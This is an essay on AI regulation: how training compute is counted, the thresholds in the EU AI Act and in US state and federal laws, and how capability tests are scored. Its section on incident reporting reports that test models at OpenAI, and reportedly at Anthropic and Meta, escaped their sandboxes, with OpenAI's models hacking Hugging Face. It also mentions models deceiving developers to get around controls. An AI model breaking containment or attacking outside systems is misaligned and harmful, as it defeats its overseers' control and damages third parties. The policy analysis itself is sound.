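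The draft guidelines accepted approximations that changed the result by less than 5%. The final guidelines allow an overall error of 30%, because developers often have to estimate before training ends. Developers are also asked to give the figure to two significant digits, which is more precision than a 30% margin can support. A company whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 could in good faith report 9.3 × 10^24 and fall below the European threshold.

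### Who wrote the rules

The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 *Issue Brief* argues that compute is a proxy for capability, so the total should exclude operations that add nothing to the finished model. The Forum is an industry association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, and a narrow count would keep more of its members' models below any threshold.

The Commission had less freedom to decide what to count, because the preamble to the AI Act already includes compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning in the total. Because it enforces the Act, it also benefits from rules that are simple to apply. Its guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the guidelines show developers how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

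The California Legislature put its rule for counting training compute in the law itself, in one sentence of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had good reason to keep its requirements light, because the governor had vetoed a more demanding bill the year before.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose the broadest count in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They want developers to count everything they spend on a project, because under a narrow rule a developer can move work into whatever is exempt. Schreier works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation and funded the other two through a fellowship.

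| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Not mentioned | Counted, except for helper models | Counted | Counted |
| Synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counted unless public | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Teacher model | Not mentioned | Not counted | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Abandoned branches | Not counted | Mostly not counted | Not mentioned | Counted |
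| Data curation | Not mentioned | Probably counted | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Number format | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Not mentioned |
| Merged models | Counted if then trained together | Counted | Not mentioned | Counted unless free and open |
| Another firm's changes | Not mentioned | One-third rule | Unclear | Left open |

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

In 2024 Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended the Forum's approach, partly because later training used so little compute compared with pretraining. A year later Heim and three other experts, in a study for the Commission, recommended counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters. They pointed to DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, which used about 20% of its training compute after pretraining. The Forum's brief came out before reasoning models did, which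 probably explains why it doesn't mention reinforcement learning. There is no good argument for leaving reinforcement learning out now, because o1 and o3 improved so much while pretraining loss stayed almost constant.

The Commission still exempts the compute used to train helper models, such as a reward model that scores the main model's answers. This exemption is harder to defend because the main model learns from those scores, but it makes little difference while reward models are small.

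Generating synthetic data takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because the model only has to run forwards. A 405-billion-parameter model would use about 8 × 10^23 operations to generate a trillion tokens, or 2% of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. But developers often keep only the best of the generated data. If they keep one token in ten, a trillion usable tokens would take 21% of Llama's total. The Commission also counts the compute used to generate the discarded data. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count because the developer needed them to find those 10.

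*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the Commission to drop synthetic data from the count, arguing that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and can't isolate the compute behind the part they do use. The objection is fair for data bought from somebody else, and the AI Office had already proposed accepting reasonable estimates there. It is much weaker for data a company generates on its own chips, because the company can count all the tokens it produced and apply the same arithmetic as above, without isolating the compute behind the ones it used.

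The Commission kept the compute used to generate synthetic data in the count, but exempted data that is publicly accessible because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. A developer could therefore reduce its total by publishing its synthetic data. Casper and colleagues also exempt free public resources, but suggest that regulators might still count any that the same developer released in about the previous six months.

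### Teacher models and abandoned branches

In distillation, a developer trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. Suppose a company uses 10^26 operations to train a teacher and 10^24 to train a student. Casper and colleagues would count 1.01 × 10^26 for the student. The Commission would count 10^24, plus the operations the teacher used to generate the student's training data. The Commission's draft did not exempt the compute used to train the teacher.

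Casper and colleagues support their rule with DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out the cost of its teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. The example is weaker than it looks because DeepSeek stated that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research. DeepSeek also built the released version of R1 on V3's base model, so most of the compute used to create the teacher went into training that base model.

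A distilled model's training compute can be counted with or without the compute used to train its teacher, and neither total is a good guide to its abilities. A distilled model is usually stronger than one trained from scratch on the same compute, but weaker than its teacher. A threshold that leaves out the teacher's compute will miss some capable small models, and it benefits every company that sells a cheap version of its best model. Counting the teacher's compute in full would treat a small model that runs on a phone as equal to the largest model its developer has trained.

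The Forum excludes branches that a developer trains and then discards, because the final model doesn't include information from them. This is right for runs that fail outright, since a company that needed three attempts doesn't have a model three times as capable, and counting the failures would penalise it for experimenting. The argument for counting discarded runs is stronger in an example from Casper and colleagues, where a company trains ten versions at 10^25 FLOP each and releases the best. All ten helped the company find the best one, just as all 100 samples did in the Commission's synthetic data example. But the Commission exempts compute that helps only through lessons people learn, and that exemption might cover the nine discarded versions.

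Even so, picking the best of ten runs generally produces a much weaker model than using ten times as much compute on one run, so 10^25 is a more accurate count than 10^26. A bigger problem is that the Forum's rule is unclear about which branches count as "discarded". A company could use a branch to write training data for the final model and then delete the branch, and the rule doesn't say whether that branch still counts as discarded.

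### Data curation and number formats

Curation means choosing and cleaning the training text, often with another model. Casper and colleagues count the compute this uses, except for filtering that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material. The Commission doesn't mention curation, but it asks developers to include all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, which seems to cover it. Curation usually adds little compute. Running a one-billion-parameter filter over Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the training total. Using a 70-billion-parameter model instead would add nearly 6%.

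The industry and both governments agree on only one item, how to treat number formats. Chips can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and using fewer bits reduces precision but increases speed. An H100 peaks at about 67 trillion operations per second in 32-bit, 989 trillion in 16-bit and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. The Forum and the Commission count every operation equally, whatever the format, and SB 53 adds up "integer or floating-point operations" without weighting them.

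The Forum favors counting operations equally at any precision because, in its view, capability depends mainly on the number of operations. US export controls on chips instead multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits. If compute thresholds did the same, a company could halve its total by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training, with little loss of quality if done well. Equal counting is therefore better for thresholds, even though the industry proposed it. Developers who use the hardware method still have to enter the chip's peak speed at the precision they trained in, because using the 16-bit figure for an 8-bit run would halve the result.

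### Merged models and the one-third rule

Developers sometimes average the parameters of several models, or start a new model from an old one's parameters. In both cases, the Commission adds up the training compute of all the models involved. The Forum does the same if the developer then trains the combination, but not for separate models that work side by side, such as a chatbot and its safety filter.

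The academics are the most lenient about compute inherited from open models. If a company downloads another firm's open model, trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and adds 2 × 10^25, the Commission would count 1.1 × 10^26. Casper and colleagues would count only the 2 × 10^25. They argue that nobody can reliably trace what went into many open models, and that these models' abilities are already available to everyone. Their approach makes sense if the aim is to measure what a company has added, but the resulting model is just as capable wherever its parameters came from.

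Under the Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. Models are presumed to pose systemic risk starting at 10^25 floating-point operations, so the cutoff for modifying one of them would be about 3.3 × 10^24.

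The AI Office had proposed a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for everyone. The Commission made the threshold relative to the original model's training compute because putting the same data through a larger model takes proportionally more compute, and it didn't want the rule to favour one size over another. The change matters most for the biggest models. A company modifying Grok-3, which took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, becomes responsible under the final rule once it uses 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 46 times the draft threshold.

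The Commission expects a modification that uses a third of a model's original training compute to change the model significantly, but gives no evidence for choosing a third over, say, a tenth. DeepSeek-R1 suggests that a third is too high. If 20% of its compute was used after pretraining, that was a quarter of the compute used for pretraining. Another company that did the same work on the base model would then have produced one of the strongest reasoning models of its time without becoming responsible for it. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls the rule forward-looking.

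The draft also covered models that crossed 10^25 only when the compute for the original and the modification was added together. The lobbying paper objected that a small firm could then incur the heaviest duties by making a minor change to a model just below the threshold. The final guidelines have no such rule. The objection was reasonable for minor changes, but its success leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 0.9 × 10^25 and another adds 0.2 × 10^25, the total exceeds the threshold, yet neither company has to assess the model's systemic risks unless the Commission singles the model out.

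California's position on fine-tuning is less clear. The bill the governor vetoed would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model once the fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California Assembly analysis. SB 53 has no such figure. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power "the person has used", which seems to exclude a firm that uses 10^24 operations to adapt another company's frontier model. But the count also includes "the original training run", and a court might read that as including a run by another company.

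### One model under four rules

Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, 1.5 × 10^25 for private synthetic data and 1.5 × 10^25 for branches it abandons. The figures below are in units of 10^25 operations, so California's threshold is 10.

| Rule | Included | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Pretraining, probably reinforcement learning | 9 | Probably not |
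| SB 53 | Pretraining, reinforcement learning | 9 | Probably not |
| European Commission | Pretraining, reinforcement learning, synthetic data | 10.5 | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues | Everything | 12 | Yes |

In Europe the model would be far above the threshold under any of these rules. In California its status depends on whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts. SB 53 lists what the count "shall include", but the list may not be complete, so the state could argue that generating the data was part of the training run. That would bring the total to 10.5 and make this a frontier model. A developer in this position would have a strong incentive to read the list as complete, and the law gives that reading some support.

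The Commission's total of 10.5 is also uncertain. If 0.6 of that was reinforcement learning compute used to train a reward model, the exemption for helper models lowers the total to 9.9. With a 30% margin of error, a developer could in good faith estimate the 10.5 as 8.1.

### Housing in the US price index

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics faced a similar decision about what to count when it measured homeowners' housing costs. Until January 1983, its main consumer price index included home purchase prices, mortgage interest, property taxes, insurance and repairs. The Bureau then switched to estimating what it would cost owners to rent their own homes, a method called rental equivalence. The change roughly halved the weight of owners' housing in the index.

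The Bureau's economists argued that a house is partly an investment, and that the index should follow the cost of living in it rather than buying it. Average mortgage rates rose from under 10% in 1978 to over 16% in 1981. The old index rose sharply with them, although most homeowners weren't buying and were still paying their old fixed rates. It also rose whenever the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates to bring inflation down.

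Official inflation for 1980 was 13.5%, but the Bureau's experimental series, which used rental equivalence, put it at about 11.2%. In *Comparing Past and Present Inflation* (2022), Marijn Bolhuis, Judd Cramer and Lawrence Summers rebuilt the older figures with today's treatment of housing. They found that inflation excluding food and energy fell by only 5 percentage points during the Federal Reserve's campaign against inflation in the early 1980s, compared with 11 in the official figures.

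Unions were the main objectors, because millions of their members had contracts that raised pay in line with the index. The Bureau had already shelved the idea in the 1970s when users couldn't agree on it. It announced the change in October 1981, when the Reagan administration was looking for spending cuts and a lower index meant smaller increases in benefits. Critics also pointed out that no homeowner pays this rent, and that rents on city flats are a poor guide to the cost of a suburban house.

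The suspicion was understandable, but the new method did not always produce the lower figure. To give unions and employers time to adjust, the Bureau kept the old method until 1985 in a separate index for wage earners, which many pay contracts and Social Security pensions followed. By 1984 mortgage rates had come down from their peak, and that year the main index rose by 4.3% while the wage earners' index rose by only 3.5%. The two indexes cover somewhat different households, but housing explains much of the gap, so for that year at least, the method the unions had defended gave their members smaller raises.

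There is no such uncertainty about who benefits from the rules for counting compute. Every exclusion lowers the total, so a developer always knows which rule it would prefer. The Forum may still be right about failed runs and number formats, but its arguments have to be judged on their merits, because self-interest would lead it to most of the same conclusions.

The Bureau also made its change easy to check by announcing it more than a year ahead and publishing figures under both methods. The Commission asks developers for one total and a description of how they reached it. Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report. This is probably their most useful proposal, and regulators could adopt it without accepting the rest. For the invented model above, the report would need only the figures 7, 2, 1.5 and 1.5. A regulator could use them to calculate the total under any of the four rules,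 and could change its rule later without asking anyone to count again.

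## Drawing the line for frontier models and developers

A regulator would learn from an itemised report how much compute went into a model, but someone would still have to decide how much is enough to bring the model under the law. Officials rarely have a theory for choosing that number. They often base it on conditions at the time and justify it later, as French budget officials did in 1981.

### The 3% deficit limit

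EU governments are supposed to keep their annual budget deficits at or below 3% of GDP. In 2010 Guy Abeille, a former official in the French finance ministry, told the newspaper *La Tribune* how he and a colleague, Roland de Villepin, had come up with the figure. At the time, François Mitterrand had just become president, his ministers had expensive plans, and a senior budget official wanted a simple rule that the president could use to refuse them. The deficit was heading for about 100 billion francs, which sounded less alarming when expressed as a little under 3% of GDP. The two men thought 1% was out of reach and 2% would put the government under too much pressure. By Abeille's account, they settled on 3% in less than an hour, without using any theory.

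The story of that hour depends on one man's memory of events three decades earlier, and nobody can check it now. The rest fits the public record. Mitterrand was committing himself to a 3% ceiling by 1982, almost ten years before governments negotiated the Maastricht treaty. Jean-Claude Trichet, who ran the French Treasury during those negotiations, is usually credited with bringing the French figure to them. The treaty, signed in February 1992, combined the 3% ceiling with a limit on public debt of 60% of GDP.

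Economists and officials then gave a reason for the ceilings. If an economy grows by 5% a year in cash terms and the government borrows 3% of GDP every year, its debt settles near 60% of GDP, because 3 divided by 5 is 0.6. Member states' debt averaged about 60% of GDP at the time, and 5% growth was plausible. But at 3% growth, the same deficit leads to a debt of about 100% of GDP. Another defence was that governments should borrow only to invest, and that public investment had averaged about 3% of GDP. Willem Buiter, Giancarlo Corsetti and Nouriel Roubini examined both reasons in *Excessive Deficits* (1993) and still thought the ceilings arbitrary.

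An arbitrary number can still be useful. Ministers can remember a 3% deficit limit and journalists can check it, as Mitterrand's officials wanted. The treaty also leaves some room for judgement, since a deficit slightly above 3% need not count as excessive if it is falling steadily or has an exceptional and temporary cause. France, whose officials devised the limit, has nevertheless exceeded it in most years since the treaty.

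### Two lines drawn around GPT-4

The AI thresholds were also set relative to the strongest models of the time. In 2023 the strongest model on the market was GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations. That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, about five times as many. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* notes that no model on the market had crossed that threshold, and finds no strong technical basis for it or for later definitions. In December, EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25, which the European Commission explained captured GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

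The tenfold gap between the US and EU compute thresholds is weak evidence of disagreement over how much compute is dangerous, because the US wanted warning of the next generation of models while the EU wanted to regulate the current one. Later laws and bills have mostly copied one of the two thresholds.

| Law or proposal | Status | Line for the model | Line for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25, as a presumption | None |
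| Executive Order 14110 | In force from October 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, with amendments of March 2026 | 10^26 | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | 10^26 | Same as California |
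| AI Risk Evaluation Act | US Senate bill, 2025 | 10^26 | None |
| Great American AI Act | US House draft, June 2026 | 10^26 | Minimum revenue for every frontier developer |
| FRONTIER Act | US House bill, July 2026 | 10^26 | Two higher tiers, by revenue and AI spending |

President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, so the United States has no general federal threshold for frontier models in force.

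The European threshold is the only one in the table that lets a developer argue for an exemption. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10^25, or of learning that it will. Along with the notice, it can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, chiefly by showing that it is less capable than the most advanced models. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the extra duties continue to apply, and the developer must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California has no procedure for exempting models above its threshold or including models below it, so a model at 0.99 × 10^26 is outside the law however capable it is.

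### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The February 2024 version of Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained at that scale. Start-ups and investors objected that nobody could tell in advance who would fall under the second clause. Wiener removed it and added a cost test, so the bill covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It covered fine-tuning of an existing model only if that cost more than $10 million.

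The $100 million cost test, which looked like a harmless reassurance for small firms, would have raised the compute threshold as compute got cheaper. Meta's Llama 3.1 run implies that 10^25 operations take about 8 million hours on an H100 chip. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $160 million. If the price halves, they cost $80 million, and the bill applies only to models that use more than 1.25 × 10^26. New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost floor too, along with a clause on distilled models. The March 2026 amendments replaced both with California's wording. Removing the floor broadened the law and removing the distillation clause narrowed it, so the amendments did not simply weaken it.

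According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, SB 1047 also covered compute providers and even auditors, while its successor, SB 53, and the RAISE Act cover only model developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, won some of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which Pho describes as unusual for a state bill.

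Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for where and how people used a system, and so put strict rules on even a large model's most basic functions.

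Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 emphasised that small models can be dangerous too. He was right, but that is a reason to add to a compute threshold, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same 10^26 threshold and adds nothing for small models. The duties changed much more. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them if they failed. SB 53 mostly requires them to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Model size was therefore probably not the main obstacle to SB 1047.

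SB 53 became narrower on its way through the legislature. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) added a revenue test of $100 million to the definition of a large developer, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September, according to a later analysis from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), further amendments made "to address opposition concerns" had raised the revenue test to $500 million, dropped independent audits due to start in 2030, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation. The bill's opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association.

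The revenue change attracted attention but probably mattered least. It is hard to name a company that had trained a model above 10^26 and earned between $100 million and $500 million a year. Whatever its revenue, any developer above 10^26 also keeps the basic duties, such as publishing a report on each new frontier model. Losing the audits mattered more, because they would have let the state check what developers wrote about themselves.

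Taking away the power to adjust definitions meant relying on the threshold to remain suitable over time. LawAI, a legal research group, had warned against this in its comments on the expert report that preceded the bill. It expected any fixed compute threshold to eventually cover harmless models, miss dangerous ones, or both, and predicted that a mechanism for updating the threshold would be dropped from the law without strong backers. SB 53 kept only a yearly recommendation from the Department of Technology, which the legislature can ignore.

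### The hack that nobody had to report

The definition of an incident also determines what developers must report, and in July 2026 it turned out to matter more than the compute threshold. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily, as no California rule required it to.

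The state meant a threshold of harm when it said the episode did not meet the reporting threshold. Under SB 53, a developer must report loss of control of a frontier model, or theft of its parameters, only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law limits to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that hurt nobody does not fit easily into any of these categories.

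OpenAI offered a different explanation, saying the law should cover models still in training or evaluation. It asked for a duty to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would help, but even if a finished product on public sale had hacked Hugging Face in the same way, SB 53 would not have required a report, because nobody was injured.

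Constantin notes that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and was now the first major AI company to ask for a stronger version. The request partly served OpenAI's interests, since it had already faced the consequences of disclosure and the new duty would bind its rivals too, but it was also correct. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original bill, and his argument has merit. SB 1047 would have required reports of incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured, including a model acting on its own without a user's request.

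The federal bill pending at the time, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), handles this better by counting any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill, points out that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. Representative Suhas Subramanyam still wanted the bill to go further, and in August he pushed to add language on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

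### Federal bills and the size of a developer

Federal lawmakers agreed early on 10^26 and argued more about which companies should carry the heaviest duties. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the AI Risk Evaluation Act would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but only Congress could put it into effect. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) provides for designating covered models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, went back to the state model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's definitions largely follow the state laws but add a revenue minimum even for ordinary frontier developers, which California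 doesn't have. A laboratory with a very large model and no sales could therefore fall outside the draft.

Obernolte and Trahan's next bill, the FRONTIER Act, added spending as a criterion. Every developer of a model above the 10^26 compute threshold has basic duties. A "large" developer must also have had revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the minimums rise to more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development costs. Very large developers must hire an independent organisation to assess their safety continuously, and *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies are in this tier. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill targets a "handful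 of companies" and not start-ups.

Spending is a better measure of an AI company's size than revenue, because investors can fund a large training run years before the company sells anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed this kind of trigger in their essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But the FRONTIER Act requires both tests, so a laboratory that spends $12 billion over three years and sells only $40 million of services is in neither higher tier.

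The bill also lets the new Under Secretary for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. This can conflict with the bill's own criteria, which require the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms. Better algorithms let a model reach a given ability with less compute, which calls for a lower compute threshold. An Under Secretary who found that 5 × 10^25 was now enough to build a dangerous model could publish that finding but could not lower the threshold to match.

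OpenAI wanted to make the state definitions national and permanent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal as a "reverse federalism" that would write SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law and then stop states from legislating on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act of July took a similar approach. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing or incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A national standard benefits developers by sparing them several slightly different sets of rules, but it would also have locked the whole country into a definition that California had narrowed to satisfy its opponents.

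By December the politics had changed. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer bills, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and note that none of the three overrides stronger state laws. They focus on powers, such as whether the government can block a release, and hardly discuss thresholds. The SAFE AI Act's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), gives no compute threshold either, though it promises a law that adapts as the technology changes.

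### The 10^25 draft and the charge of capture

In October 2026 another draft was circulating in Congress with a line at 10^25. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attributed it to Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post, which says that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A year earlier, Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a company or industry bends the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Anthropic replied that a lower line would affect it more than most companies.

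Sacks has a point, at least on cost. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations cost about $16 million, which a start-up can raise in a single funding round. Because the price per operation keeps falling, a bill with a 10^25 threshold and no other test would soon cover companies with a few dozen employees. Fixed compliance costs would take a much larger share of their revenue. If audits and paperwork cost $2 million a year, that is 20% of revenue for a company with $10 million in sales and 0.04% for one with $5 billion.

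The capture objection no longer applies if the bill also has a size test, which Anthropic had asked for before. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, from 2025, defines its scope by a combination of compute, cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, and says the rules should not apply to start-ups and very small companies. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 after the revenue test had gone up to $500 million. A company trying to burden small rivals with paperwork would probably have done neither. Calling the bill "capture" doesn't settle whether the 2026 draft has an adequate exemption, which depends on its text.

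What Anthropic disclosed later helps explain its reply. In December 2026 co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan wrote the same and added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. A threshold of 10^26 excludes those models, while a threshold of 10^25 would probably include most of them. The choice between the two would not affect a rival whose models all exceed 10^26.

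That supports Anthropic's claim if the comparison is with other leading developers, but not if it is with start-ups, which would go from no duties to a full set. Anthropic also already publishes safety frameworks and detailed reports on its models, so a law requiring them would burden it less than a company starting from nothing. Anthropic could have more models covered by the lower line than its main rivals and still find the duties easier to bear than almost anyone.

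Sacks is also an interested party, since his venture capital firm invests in start-ups. If capture means an industry getting the rule it wants, SB 53 is the better-documented example. A legislative committee recorded that the bill's authors had dropped audits and narrowed its scope to address the concerns of opponents, many of them from industry.

### What the December disclosure leaves open

McCandlish did not say how the figure was calculated. The method could easily decide which side of the line a model is on, because a total that leaves out synthetic data can be under 10^26 when the European total for the same model is over it. Readers also can't tell from the word "most" which models were above the line.

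SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above 10^26. The duty to publish a report before release, though, applies model by model. Anthropic could therefore be a frontier developer and still not have to publish reports on most of its new models, including some that set performance records. Anthropic publishes reports anyway, but the law would not require a less forthcoming company in the same position to do so.

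Anthropic's status as a frontier developer may be less certain than it looks. Epoch AI's speculative estimate put Claude Opus 4 above California's compute threshold, but if outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute are generally too high, the model may have been below it. Regulators could settle the question by asking Anthropic how much compute it used to train the model.

### Fixed lines and moving lines

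A fixed threshold covers more models as companies buy more compute. The Centre for the Governance of AI forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028 and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26, both 90% ranges. It expects the number of models added each year to rise. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and concludes that a threshold meant for a handful of systems is on course to cover a couple of hundred.

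Both projections predate the December disclosures. They rest on estimates of past training runs and on the assumption that leading models will keep using more compute. If Anthropic's models used less compute than outsiders thought, and could still set records, the estimated number of models above 10^26 may already be too high, and the actual number may grow more slowly than forecast. The effect on the 10^25 forecast is probably smaller, because nobody has suggested that leading models use less than that. One company's figures can't show how far off the forecasts are, since OpenAI and Google could be using far more compute.

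If fewer models exceed the thresholds than forecast, the thresholds could be missing more of the capable ones. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year. If a model took 10^26 operations to train in 2025, an equally capable one would take 3.3 × 10^25 in 2026, 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027 and about 4 × 10^24 in 2028, which is below both the Californian and the European thresholds.

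One alternative is a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. The same forecast projects that this rule would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, few enough that a small agency could plausibly examine each one.

By mid-2025 estimates, the largest training run was Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, so a line set at one-tenth of the largest run would have been 4.6 × 10^25. Claude Opus 4 would have been above it, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B below it. If a company then trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the line would move to 5 × 10^26, and the law would no longer cover Grok-3, although nothing about Grok-3 had changed. The company with the biggest budget would, in effect, set the line for everyone else. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run to know their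 own duties, and companies seldom publish that figure.

Whether the threshold should rise with the frontier depends on which risks lawmakers fear. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon stays just as dangerous when a rival builds a bigger one, so a rising threshold will exempt dangerous models from the law. A rising threshold makes more sense if lawmakers worry about abilities nobody has seen before, because the newest and largest models then deserve most of the attention and older ones can be exempted once people understand them. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define catastrophic risk partly by weapons that kill more than 50 people, which is the first kind of risk, so a threshold that only rises is an odd choice for them.

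The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a "dynamic definition" based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with the private sector. The think tank, whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, openly wants to keep the category small. The idea still has merit, because the laws are really about capability. But a capability definition would also have covered the Claude models that used less than 10^26 operations, so it would not have made the category smaller.

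The EU already combines the two approaches. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, a standard that moves, and uses the fixed 10^25 line to decide which developers must notify the Commission. As the frontier advances, a developer with an ordinary model at 1.2 × 10^25 should find it easier to show that the model is no longer among the most advanced. If developers tried this for half of the 103 to 306 forecast models, the Commission would have about 50 to 150 arguments to judge by the end of 2028. That is a lot of work, but it puts the burden of proof on developers, who have the evidence. They would have to rely largely on test scores, however, and would have an incentive to keep those scores low.

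## Scoring a capability test

A developer wants high scores when selling a model and low scores when seeking an exemption. It can change the score without changing the model, because the score also depends on the tasks, tools, spending limit, number of attempts and marking. METR's time horizon is a good test to examine in full because METR documents nearly all of its choices.

### From a task to a time horizon

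Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program must be able to mark each task, which rules out most office work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, so one hour and four hours average to two. The professionals get the same instructions as the AI and no background on the project. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours for a new hire and probably less for someone who knows the code.

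Few of the tasks are long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *How to game the METR plot* had complained that only 14 tasks lasted one to four hours and that METR had made their topics public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems. The post also shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours.

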